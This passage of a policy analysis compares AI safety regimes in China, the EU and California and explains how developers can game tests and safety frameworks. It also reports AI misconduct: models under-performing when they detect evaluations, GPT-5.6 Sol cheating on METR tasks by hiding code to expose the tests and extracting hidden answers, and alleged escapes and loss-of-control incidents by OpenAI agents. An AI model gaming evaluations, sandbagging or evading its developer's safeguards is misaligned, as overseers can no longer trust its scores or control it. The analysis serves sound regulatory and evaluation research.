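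The public records also differ. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents involving their agents, sometimes under pressure from journalists and outside researchers. The Chinese authorities publish a list of successful filings. So a count of known incidents would partly measure how much each country's companies and officials disclose.

A fair comparison would require two jurisdictions to regulate the same danger in different ways. One might set a maximum success rate for unaided attacks on an approved network, while the other might let developers choose and justify their own limits. Researchers could then compare which models each system stopped and what criminals did with the models it let through. So far only the second approach exists, because no jurisdiction has set a binding maximum score for a dangerous capability.

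## How each approach can be gamed

A developer that wants only to comply will look for the easiest way to satisfy the rule, whether or not that makes its model safer. It can try to raise its score under a pass-fail criterion, or adjust its documents under a process mandate, particularly how much it promises in them. Many of these methods are legal, so a regulator that discovers them may still be unable to punish anyone.

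### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. People usually quote a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A model's score on a safety test depends on how safely it answers questions in general and on how well it handles the particular questions in the test. Without a pass mark, developers have little reason to train for those particular questions, so the score is a fair guide to general safety. Suppose the law then requires 90 percent and a model scores 84. The developer could spend six months making the model safer in general or a week training it on the test questions, and either might raise the score to 90. If most developers train on the test questions, the score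 becomes a worse guide to general safety than it was before the law set a pass mark.

The best-known case of this in regulation involves diesel cars. American regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory while the car follows a set driving pattern. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting almost half a million diesel cars with software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

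*The Law of the Test*, a 2017 article by Coglianese and Nash, examines the case alongside an earlier one. In 1998, seven truck engine makers agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion. The government had accused them of programming their engines to pass the laboratory test but, in steady highway driving, to burn less fuel and emit far more nitrogen oxides. The same weakness thus appeared twice in one industry, under a numerical limit with a detailed test procedure. The fixed, public procedure made results comparable between manufacturers, but it also meant that programmers knew exactly what their software had to detect.

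Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's cars by driving them on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached. US law already banned software of this kind, known as a defeat device, and Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Enforcing the emissions limit therefore required both a separate ban on cheating and someone to measure the cars outside the official test.

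AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody programmed them to. In the glossary of the EU Code, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and under-performing.

### A leaderboard in 2025

AI companies were tuning models to public rankings before any frontier law existed. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised its high ranking on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned the experimental version that ranked second for conversation. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

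Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, though readers could easily miss it. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh and colleagues published later that month, counted 27 private variants that Meta had tried on the site before the release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score would typically have been about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone.

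A legal test could be gamed in the same way unless the law ensured that the company sells the version it tested. The Chinese standard requires a new assessment after each important update, but Bit Wise found little clarity in the 2024 draft on what counts as important. A company could file a cautious version and then loosen it in small steps, none of which it considers important.

### Openings in the Chinese output test

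The provider writes its own question bank, and the minimums in the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions. The other 870 can be easy. If a chatbot gives bad answers to 15 percent of the required questions and to none of the easy ones, it gives about 170 bad answers across the whole bank, or 8.5 percent, and will pass almost every time.

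A bigger bank can make the test even weaker, because the minimums are fixed numbers of questions, not shares of the bank. If 8,870 of 10,000 questions are easy, a chatbot could fail 80 percent of the 1,130 required ones and still average only 9 percent bad answers overall. The refusal tests would expose a failure rate that high on the political and discrimination risks, but not on the other 14. Consultants' advice that companies write 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 may therefore produce a more thorough test or a more diluted one, depending on what the extra questions are.

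The required questions needn't be hard either, because Appendix B calls for a "representative" bank but sets no level of difficulty. A company could meet the minimum on endangering people's health with 20 sensible but easy questions about medicines. An official who read the bank would find it harder to object to these than to plainly trivial questions.

The refusal tests have the same gap. Their first bank of 500 questions needs 20 on each of 17 risks, or 340 in total. If a model refused all of the other 160, it could wrongly answer about 7 percent of the 340 and still reach a 95 percent refusal rate over the whole bank. The second bank contains questions that the model must answer, and the required subjects take up 260 places. A developer could fill the remaining 240 with questions that no model would refuse, such as what temperature water boils at. The model could then refuse nearly one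 in ten of the harmless questions on sensitive subjects and stay within the limit on over-refusal.

A company could game the test more directly through training. Clause 5.1 suggests that a company keep a bank of questions that cause its model to produce risky output, use the bank to optimise the model, and then test again. When assessing model training, the assessor checks that the company has taken technical measures such as this one. Neither clause 5.1 nor the instructions for building the test bank include a requirement to keep training questions out of the test. The company could train the model on all 2,000 test questions until none of its answers were risky, then draw its sample of 1,000 from the same 2,000.

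The drafters had a good reason to suggest such training. A model that learns to answer risky questions safely may also handle similar questions better, and every serious developer trains its models this way. But nobody can tell from the score alone whether a model has learned the general lesson or memorised the answers. The usual solution is to keep some of the test questions out of training.

The company also draws the sample. If the model gives bad answers to 220 of the 2,000 questions in a bank, or 11 percent, a random draw of 1,000 will contain 100 or fewer bad answers, and so pass, about 9 percent of the time. The instructions require a random draw, but they do not limit the number of draws or require the company to record every attempt. Once its staff have marked all 2,000 answers, a computer can draw new samples in seconds, and 20 draws would give the company about an 84 percent chance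 of at least one that passes.

The company can also mark answers generously, since it writes the rules for recognising each risk. The automated check may search for keywords from a library the company compiled, so a model that has learned to avoid those words could give a biased answer and still pass.

The limits on training data also leave some room for gaming. No source may contain more than 5 percent "illegal and unhealthy" content, and the standard defines a source as a domain name, a data provider, an open dataset "or the like". A website with 12 percent such content would fail on its own. If a data provider sold it in a bundle with two clean websites of the same size, the provider would be at 4 percent, which is under the limit. The later filtering of all training data would still apply to the bundle.

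The EU Code partly restricts developers from gaming tests by training on them. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give outside evaluators access to models already on the market. Signatories may not train on the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission, and may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. The training ban does not cover a developer's own tests, but Measure 7.3 partly fills that gap by requiring the Model Report to describe the limitations of the developer's safeguards. The Code gives the example that training on examples of bad behaviour may make future instances harder to identify.

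### How Chinese companies prepare

Companies prepare for the filing, and firms such as NetEase sell them help with it. According to Bit Wise, the largest technology companies probably have teams that work only on the content of models already in use.

This preparation may be more meaningful than the loopholes in the text suggest. Officials receive the test questions with the filing, so they can see whether the questions are too easy. Bit Wise explains the monthly updates as a way to keep up with changing censorship directives, though the standard doesn't say how many questions must change, so replacing one might be enough. Most importantly, a company that trains its model on its own question bank will pass the authorities' unpublished tests only if the training also works on questions the model hasn't seen.

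Repeated rounds of official testing weaken this protection somewhat. A company that fails, retrains and tries again learns each time what the officials object to. A consultant who has guided 20 companies through the process has presumably learned a great deal about it.

Bit Wise offers slight evidence that companies do more than the published test demands. The draft standard did not require testing whether a model could be tricked, yet simple tricks on political subjects did not work on the commercial Chinese models of the time. Political content is also what officials check most carefully, so a company that wanted only to comply would put less effort into other risks, such as unsafe medical advice, where it faces little scrutiny beyond its own test.

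### Paper compliance

A company complies only on paper when it produces every document the law requires but none of them affects a decision. Suppose that in March the managers set a release date, and in April a consultant writes the risk assessment. The assessment may be accurate and well written, but nobody would have postponed the release because of it.

Companies can also game the document checks in the Chinese standard. Bit Wise cites L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who argues that companies may train on data that breaks the rules and conceal it. If a company invents its own sampling records, an assessor who reviews 10 percent of them will still find them in order.

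Forgery is risky, though, and a developer seldom needs it under a process mandate. The developer writes its own tiers, so it can place them where its models won't reach them soon. It can also make a model appear to fall below a tier by getting a low score on a capability evaluation, and the easiest way to do that is to test half-heartedly. A model that can break into a network in 20 percent of attempts will fail five in a row about a third of the time, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 50. A developer that stops after five failures can truthfully say that it has seen no sign of the capability.

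The EU Code requires the Model Report to explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how they scored the tests and, where possible, how the scores compare with human scores. A reader at the AI Office could notice the five attempts. SB 53 requires only a published summary, which may well omit the number of attempts.

### Vague commitments

SB 53 holds a developer to its own promises, so a cautious lawyer will advise the developer to make vague ones, such as "We will consider outside testing where appropriate."

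Two studies propose ways to measure the quality of these documents. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) has seven criteria covering whether a framework would work if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. It suggests grades from A to F but doesn't grade any company.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. SaferAI is a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every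 criterion would have scored 52 percent.

Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. The first two commitments would bind a company most tightly.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the study, and the companies had written most of these frameworks voluntarily, so the scores don't prove that anyone was gaming a law. Someone would have to score the frameworks again to find out whether legal liability has made them vaguer or more precise. Goodhart's law would also apply to the scores if a regulator adopted the 65 criteria as a checklist, because companies could add the missing sentences without changing how they work.

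### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the accusation and OpenAI's response.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework requires special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI departed from its own framework, one of the four breaches SB 53 names.

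OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model.

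Whether OpenAI had to apply the safeguards depends on whether the framework requires them for any model with high cyber capability or only for one that is also autonomous. Under the second reading, the company again had considerable discretion. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

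The Midas Project also disputed this part, pointing out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that from his reading of the documents, the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

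OpenAI may be right about what it meant, and it stated its interpretation openly, where critics could attack it. But a developer that wanted to escape a commitment could do the same by wording it ambiguously, waiting until a model triggers it, and then announcing the convenient meaning on the day of release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but whether they would treat a safety framework the same way is an open question.

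The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

### Changing the promise

A developer can also amend an inconvenient commitment before it applies. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. A developer could therefore weaken its framework, release a model the next day that the old version would not have allowed, and explain the change publicly four weeks later.

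In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic published the change, but because of the timing, the stricter version never applied to a released model.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks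 the whole industry should do, and adds published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The reason is serious, and it resembles the argument for a legal limit that binds all competitors at once. It also shows how little a voluntary limit protects the public when the company expects to be close to the limit and its rivals don't have one. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 two months earlier and treated the scaling policy as voluntary, so the revision did not necessarily change its legal duties. A company that wants only to comply can keep two documents, with its minimum commitments in the compliance framework and its more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy, where breaking them doesn't breach the framework.

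A company can even write a framework that permits it to change its own requirements later. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first publicly acknowledged the adjustment. OpenAI could have used that clause while still complying with the framework.

Developers also amend their frameworks to correct mistakes and add tests, so freezing every framework would be a poor answer. The direction and timing of a change are better clues to whether it is an evasion. Tightening a threshold six months before a release is unlikely to be one, but loosening it in the week before a release is worth questioning.

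### Late reports and weak monitoring

Most reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident. A developer that monitors its agents badly will learn of fewer incidents and so have fewer to report.

The California Attorney General's office alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI overlooked early signs of its agents' escape. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

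OpenAI may have had no duty to disclose the rest. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of SB 53, critical safety incidents include loss of control that results in injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The developer is the first to judge whether its agent evaded a safeguard deliberately or got past it by accident, and if it judges that it was an accident, it may decide that it has nothing to report.

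The EU Code makes it harder for developers to plead ignorance. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or suspecting "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. It must search for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, and keep what it finds for at least five years. A company could still argue about what was reasonable to suspect.

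The Code normally requires a signatory to update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months, but the signatory may skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. A company that releases models often could use this exception repeatedly to delay updates, though each new model would need its own report.

### What makes paper compliance harder

The Code requires each framework update to have a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the company changed the document. A company that loosens a threshold must therefore give the AI Office a written reason. The reason may be a bad one, but the company then has to defend it if something goes wrong.

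The Code also makes ambiguous wording harder to exploit. Under its recitals, signatories are to interpret every commitment in light of the objective "to assess and mitigate systemic risks". If a company claimed that an ambiguous sentence excused it from a safeguard, the AI Office could ask which reading better serves that objective. SB 53's list of duties has no comparable instruction, so a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would depend more on the wording.

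California relies more on liability for false statements. A developer can write a vague promise, but it is liable if it falsely claims to have kept a precise one. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) considers the maximum fine of $1 million per violation high enough to encourage "proactive compliance and documentation". Documentation is the easier of the two to achieve, since a company can produce it while complying only on paper.

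Audits help with some of this. An independent auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company wrote its risk assessment after deciding to release the model, or stopped testing after five attempts.

### Who can notice

The methods differ in who can discover them and in whether the discovery would establish a breach.

| Method | Who could notice | What would show it | Whether it is a breach |
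|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions in the bank | Officials who receive the bank | The questions | Doubtful if the bank meets the minimums |
| Training on the test questions | Anyone who can question the model | A much lower score on new questions of the same kind | The Chinese testing clauses do not forbid it |
| Drawing samples until one passes | Staff, or officials who ask for every draw | Records of the draws | Unclear |
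| A lenient tier or a vague promise | Anyone who reads the framework | The text | Usually not in California; the AI Office could reject the justification |
| A convenient amendment | Anyone who compares the versions | Both texts and the date of the release | Not in California if the developer publishes and justifies it |
| Half-hearted capability tests | Auditors, or testers who try harder | Test records, or a higher score | Possibly under the Code; in California only if the framework promised better |
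| Skipping a promised safeguard | Staff, auditors and sometimes careful outsiders | Internal records | Yes |

Training to the test is probably the easiest of these to expose. Suppose a company reports a qualified rate of 97 percent, and an outsider writes 1,000 new questions in the same style and finds a rate of 85 percent. Chance alone would not produce a gap that large. The outsider needs access to the same unfiltered model, which anyone can get if its weights are open, but does not need documents or informants. Similarly, the researchers in West Virginia could test Volkswagen's cars without its permission.

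For a closed Chinese model, only the authorities can make this comparison reliably from outside the company, because they see the company's reported score and can arrange access to the model. They have never published one, so the public doesn't know how often companies train models specifically to pass the test.

Under process mandates, the gaming that outsiders can easily see is mostly legal. Anyone can read a published framework and complain that its thresholds are lenient, as Stelling and colleagues did with 12 frameworks. Breaking a framework's promises is illegal but usually hidden. The Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex was unusual because the group could make it from public statements alone. That was possible only because OpenAI's framework was specific enough to contradict, and a vaguer one would have protected the company better.

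Half-hearted capability tests are harder to expose than inflated scores. Testing a model on new questions will reveal that it memorised the old ones, but to show that a developer underestimated its model, someone has to get better results from it than the developer did. That takes skill, time and a version of the model without the usual refusals. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to such a version once the model is on the market, and forbids legal retaliation against those who follow the rules and publish their findings. The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models applies here too.

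## Which approach keeps up with the science of testing

A legal limit on a test score can fail in three ways. The test may lack *validity*, meaning that it doesn't measure the danger legislators had in mind. It may lack *repeatability*, meaning that two competent testers can get different scores from the same model. Or every new model may score near the top of the scale, so officials can't tell a slightly more dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

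Process mandates also depend on tests, because developers define their own risk tiers on the same kinds of scale. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that safety evaluation under the EU's AI Act relies at some level on valid benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). A bad test can therefore mislead officials under either form of law, but the two forms differ in who decides when to abandon the test and how quickly they can do so.

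### Different scores for the same model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

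METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A model plays them through a harness, the software that presents the game and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

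On the Standard harness, the score also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. It was 62.7 percent at the maximum setting, 17.5 percent at the low setting, and 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, so a tester couldn't assume that more reasoning would always raise the score.

Readers can easily miss such differences. Astra's score of 99.9 percent was widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the comparison without mentioning the different harnesses.

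A law could reduce this ambiguity by counting a model's highest score under any setting. That would suit tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can also choose the best setting. But after a model has passed, someone may find a setting that raises its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) describes such an increase for GPT-5.6 Sol. An unchanged model could therefore comply one month and break the limit the next.

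Smaller differences remain even when testers agree on the main settings. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six research-level mathematics problems in each of two runs, one through its web app and one through Epoch's software, but each run solved two problems that the other missed. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on the same set, eight of the 48 problems ran into connection errors, and Epoch generally marked these as wrong. Doing so was a reasonable way to finish the test on time, but connection errors would be a poor reason to find a model below a legal limit on dangerous capability.

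The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that a system's performance depends heavily on the prompt and the test examples. This makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous, which a developer would need to show under a capability limit.

### A limit of 24 hours

A hypothetical law could forbid releasing any model with a time horizon above 24 hours unless a regulator has approved its safeguards. Officials would apply the limit to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

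| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 percent confidence interval | Result if the estimate decides | Result if the lower end decides | Result if the upper end decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below the limit | Below | Above |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above the limit | Below | Above |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Above the limit | Unknown | Above |

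The legislature would have to choose a row and a column, and neither choice is purely technical. If the law used the lower end of the interval, the state would have to prove that the model is too capable, while if it used the upper end, the developer would have to prove that it isn't. Using the upper end would mean that the model in the example needs approval no matter how the testers treat cheating, but so might many weaker models whose results are uncertain.

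The choice of row is also awkward. If cheating counts as failure, each detected attempt lowers the time horizon, so a model could stay under the limit by cheating more, even though failure seems a fair score when the model didn't do the task. Counting cheating as success would treat a model that stole an answer as if it could do days of skilled work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in that row is so wide.

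A law could name METR's usual method and accept the result of 11.3 hours. Officials in different places would then at least reach the same verdict with the same data. They would still have to detect cheating, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR also reached a conclusion without a reliable time horizon. It looked at other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It therefore didn't believe that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Unlike a pass-fail criterion based only on the time horizon, a process mandate allows this kind of judgement.

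But outsiders can't check such a judgement as easily as a score. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, and that both sides understood the review to cover only confidential information. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Room at the top of the scale

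Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a difficult test can become easy. The set originally had 50 research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best model scored 6.3 percent and most leading models scored zero (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent.

Records in between included 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, 31 percent in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38 percent in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If a legislature had chosen 50 percent in July 2025 as a warning level for the distant future, it would have had little more than a year to prepare.

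The test changed as well. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased tenfold the amount of text a model could process and produce on each problem, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Two months later, Epoch corrected errors affecting two problems and adjusted several models' scores. The largest revision followed in June 2026. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, which left 43.

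Nineteen of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. If each error had caused Epoch to reject a right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 percent on the original set. A legal limit of 70 percent could then never have applied to a model that answered every problem correctly. The scores of 38 percent on the old set and 97.6 percent on the new one are not directly comparable, because part of the rise reflects a better test.

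Epoch has since helped create a harder benchmark. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check the proof. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored near the top of the scale on another mathematics benchmark, scored 3 percent on this one, or about two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem.

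A legal limit can still work after some saturation. If the law restricts models that score above 30 percent on a test and every new model scores 98, officials still know that each one is over the limit. But they can no longer use the test to tell the models apart, so they must either restrict them all equally or find a harder test. They also have to ask whether 30 percent was ever the point where the danger began.

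### Whether the test measures the danger

Even if a test score is repeatable and well below the maximum, it is useless for a law if it measures the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

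The review covers academic benchmarks and stops in 2024, so it doesn't describe the private tests that developers now use for severe risks. But it shows that a legislature couldn't simply pick a published benchmark and assume someone had checked what it measured.

More recently, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as bias or refusal, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Agreement was often weak for the safety concepts. A developer's model could do well on one test of a safety concept and badly on another, so a law with pass-fail criteria would have to specify which test counts.

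Weak agreement doesn't prove that either test is bad, because a word such as "bias" can cover several distinct problems. But Desai and colleagues also found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias, so it may measure something other than bias. They note that recent commercial model releases often report this score and no other bias benchmark. If a state set a minimum BBQ accuracy to protect against discrimination, a developer might pass mainly because its model had become better at reasoning.

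Human markers don't always solve the problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' answers about mental health. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.087 and 0.295. At that level, a model near the pass mark could pass or fail depending on which psychiatrist marked its answers. The paper attributes the low agreement to a vague definition of what the psychiatrists were rating, and recommends improving the definitions instead of abandoning the research.

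Coding tests can be faulty too, even though a program either works or it doesn't. The industry relied for some time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after experts removed faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

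Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. A model that wrote correct code for every problem might score only about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent and had risen only six points in six months, so the test's faults may explain at least part of the slowdown.

OpenAI also found that all the leading models it checked had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. In some cases, a model could reproduce the original programmer's fix word for word. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. The faulty tests lowered scores and memorised answers raised them, so nobody could work out a model's real ability from its total score.

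OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

If 30 percent of the tasks were broken and models passed 80.3 percent of all tasks, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. That is possible because some tests accepted incomplete work. Other tests were too strict, and with errors in both directions, a regulator couldn't correct the score by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

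OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use to judge its models, though the audits also cast doubt on its own high scores. It dropped both tests without waiting for a legislature or an agency. If a statute had set a limit based on SWE-bench Verified, that limit would have stayed in force until someone with legal authority changed it.

### The Chinese rule from 2023 to 2025

China's output standard went through four versions in two years. TC260 published the first draft in October 2023 and the technical document TC260-003 in February 2024. A draft of the national standard followed in May 2024, and the final version took effect on 1 November 2025.

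The final standard kept the main numbers from the October 2023 draft, including the 31 risks, the minimum question bank size, the sample sizes, the 90 percent pass mark and the two refusal rates.

The drafters changed other parts of the rule:

- **Data sources.** The 5 percent limit on unacceptable content remained, but the first draft required companies to put an offending source on a blacklist. Later versions tell them not to collect from it or train on it.
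- **Output checks.** TC260-003 required separate samples for human markers, keyword searches and classification software. The final standard combines the two automated checks.
- **Status of the numbers.** TC260-003 had the refusal rates and the training-data rates in its main text, whereas the final standard has them only in its reference appendix.

Removing one check makes the test slightly easier to pass for a model near the limit. If a model gives bad answers 9 percent of the time, its chance of passing rises from about 68 percent with three independent checks to 77 percent with two.

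Models improved a lot over those two years, but the authorities didn't raise the pass mark. They may still consider 10 percent bad answers tolerable in a chatbot's unfiltered output, or they may have kept the number because companies had already organised their compliance around it. Companies' scores aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether most models now pass easily.

### A fixed pass mark with new questions

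Supporters of pass-fail criteria have a good reply to the charge that fixed tests go out of date. The Chinese standard fixes the pass mark but requires companies to update their test questions every month. When a new rumour or a new nickname for a banned subject spreads online, the company can add questions about it while the required score stays at 90 percent.

This works fairly well for content because an employee can write a question about a new rumour in a few minutes. The state also decides which answers are unacceptable, so it can settle many arguments about validity by decree, but not the question of whether a model can break into a hospital network.

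Saturation does little harm here either. The state wants every chatbot to give acceptable answers, so it need not worry if they all score 99 percent on fair questions. But when every new model exceeds a limit on dangerous capability, the regulator has to decide what to do about all of them.

New questions for a capability test are much harder to produce. Expert mathematicians write the FrontierMath problems, and Epoch still had to correct or remove 42 percent of the full collection. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the old Tier 4. This gave its models no obvious advantage, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 percent of those 28 problems and 50 percent of the ones Epoch kept to itself. For a legal test, though, a regulator would probably have to find other funding, or at least keep all the answers from the companies being tested.

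Keeping the new questions as hard as the old ones is more difficult. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen older vulnerabilities in training, so it built another version from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 |
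|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

If the law set a maximum score of 50 percent, both models would exceed it on the first test but not on the second. Some of the gap may come from memorised vulnerabilities, and some from harder tasks or different scoring. The lower scores don't mean that the models became less dangerous over the summer, since Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities while taking the newer test.

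A regulator could handle this by running the old and new tests on the same models before switching. School examiners do something similar, called *equating*, to make marks from different years comparable. If the old limit had been 80 percent on ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been just below it. Sol scored 5.5 percent on the new version, so the new limit could be set slightly above that. GPT-6 Astra would exceed the limit on both tests.

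Two models are far too few for a reliable conversion. If GPT-5.6 Sol had memorised part of the old test, its score of 78.5 percent would overstate its ability, and the new limit would carry over the error. The regulator would need many models, access to versions without the usual safeguards, and staff who could repeat the work whenever the test changed. A legislature could still set the level of danger in law and leave the test to the regulator, but it would also have to fund a testing body.

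### How quickly process mandates change

Under a process mandate, a developer can replace a bad test as soon as it discovers the problem. The Code's duty to use "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations can also require the developer to do so. A company that relied on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 could have defended that choice. By March 2026, with the text of the Code unchanged, it would have had to explain why it was still using a test that OpenAI had publicly abandoned.

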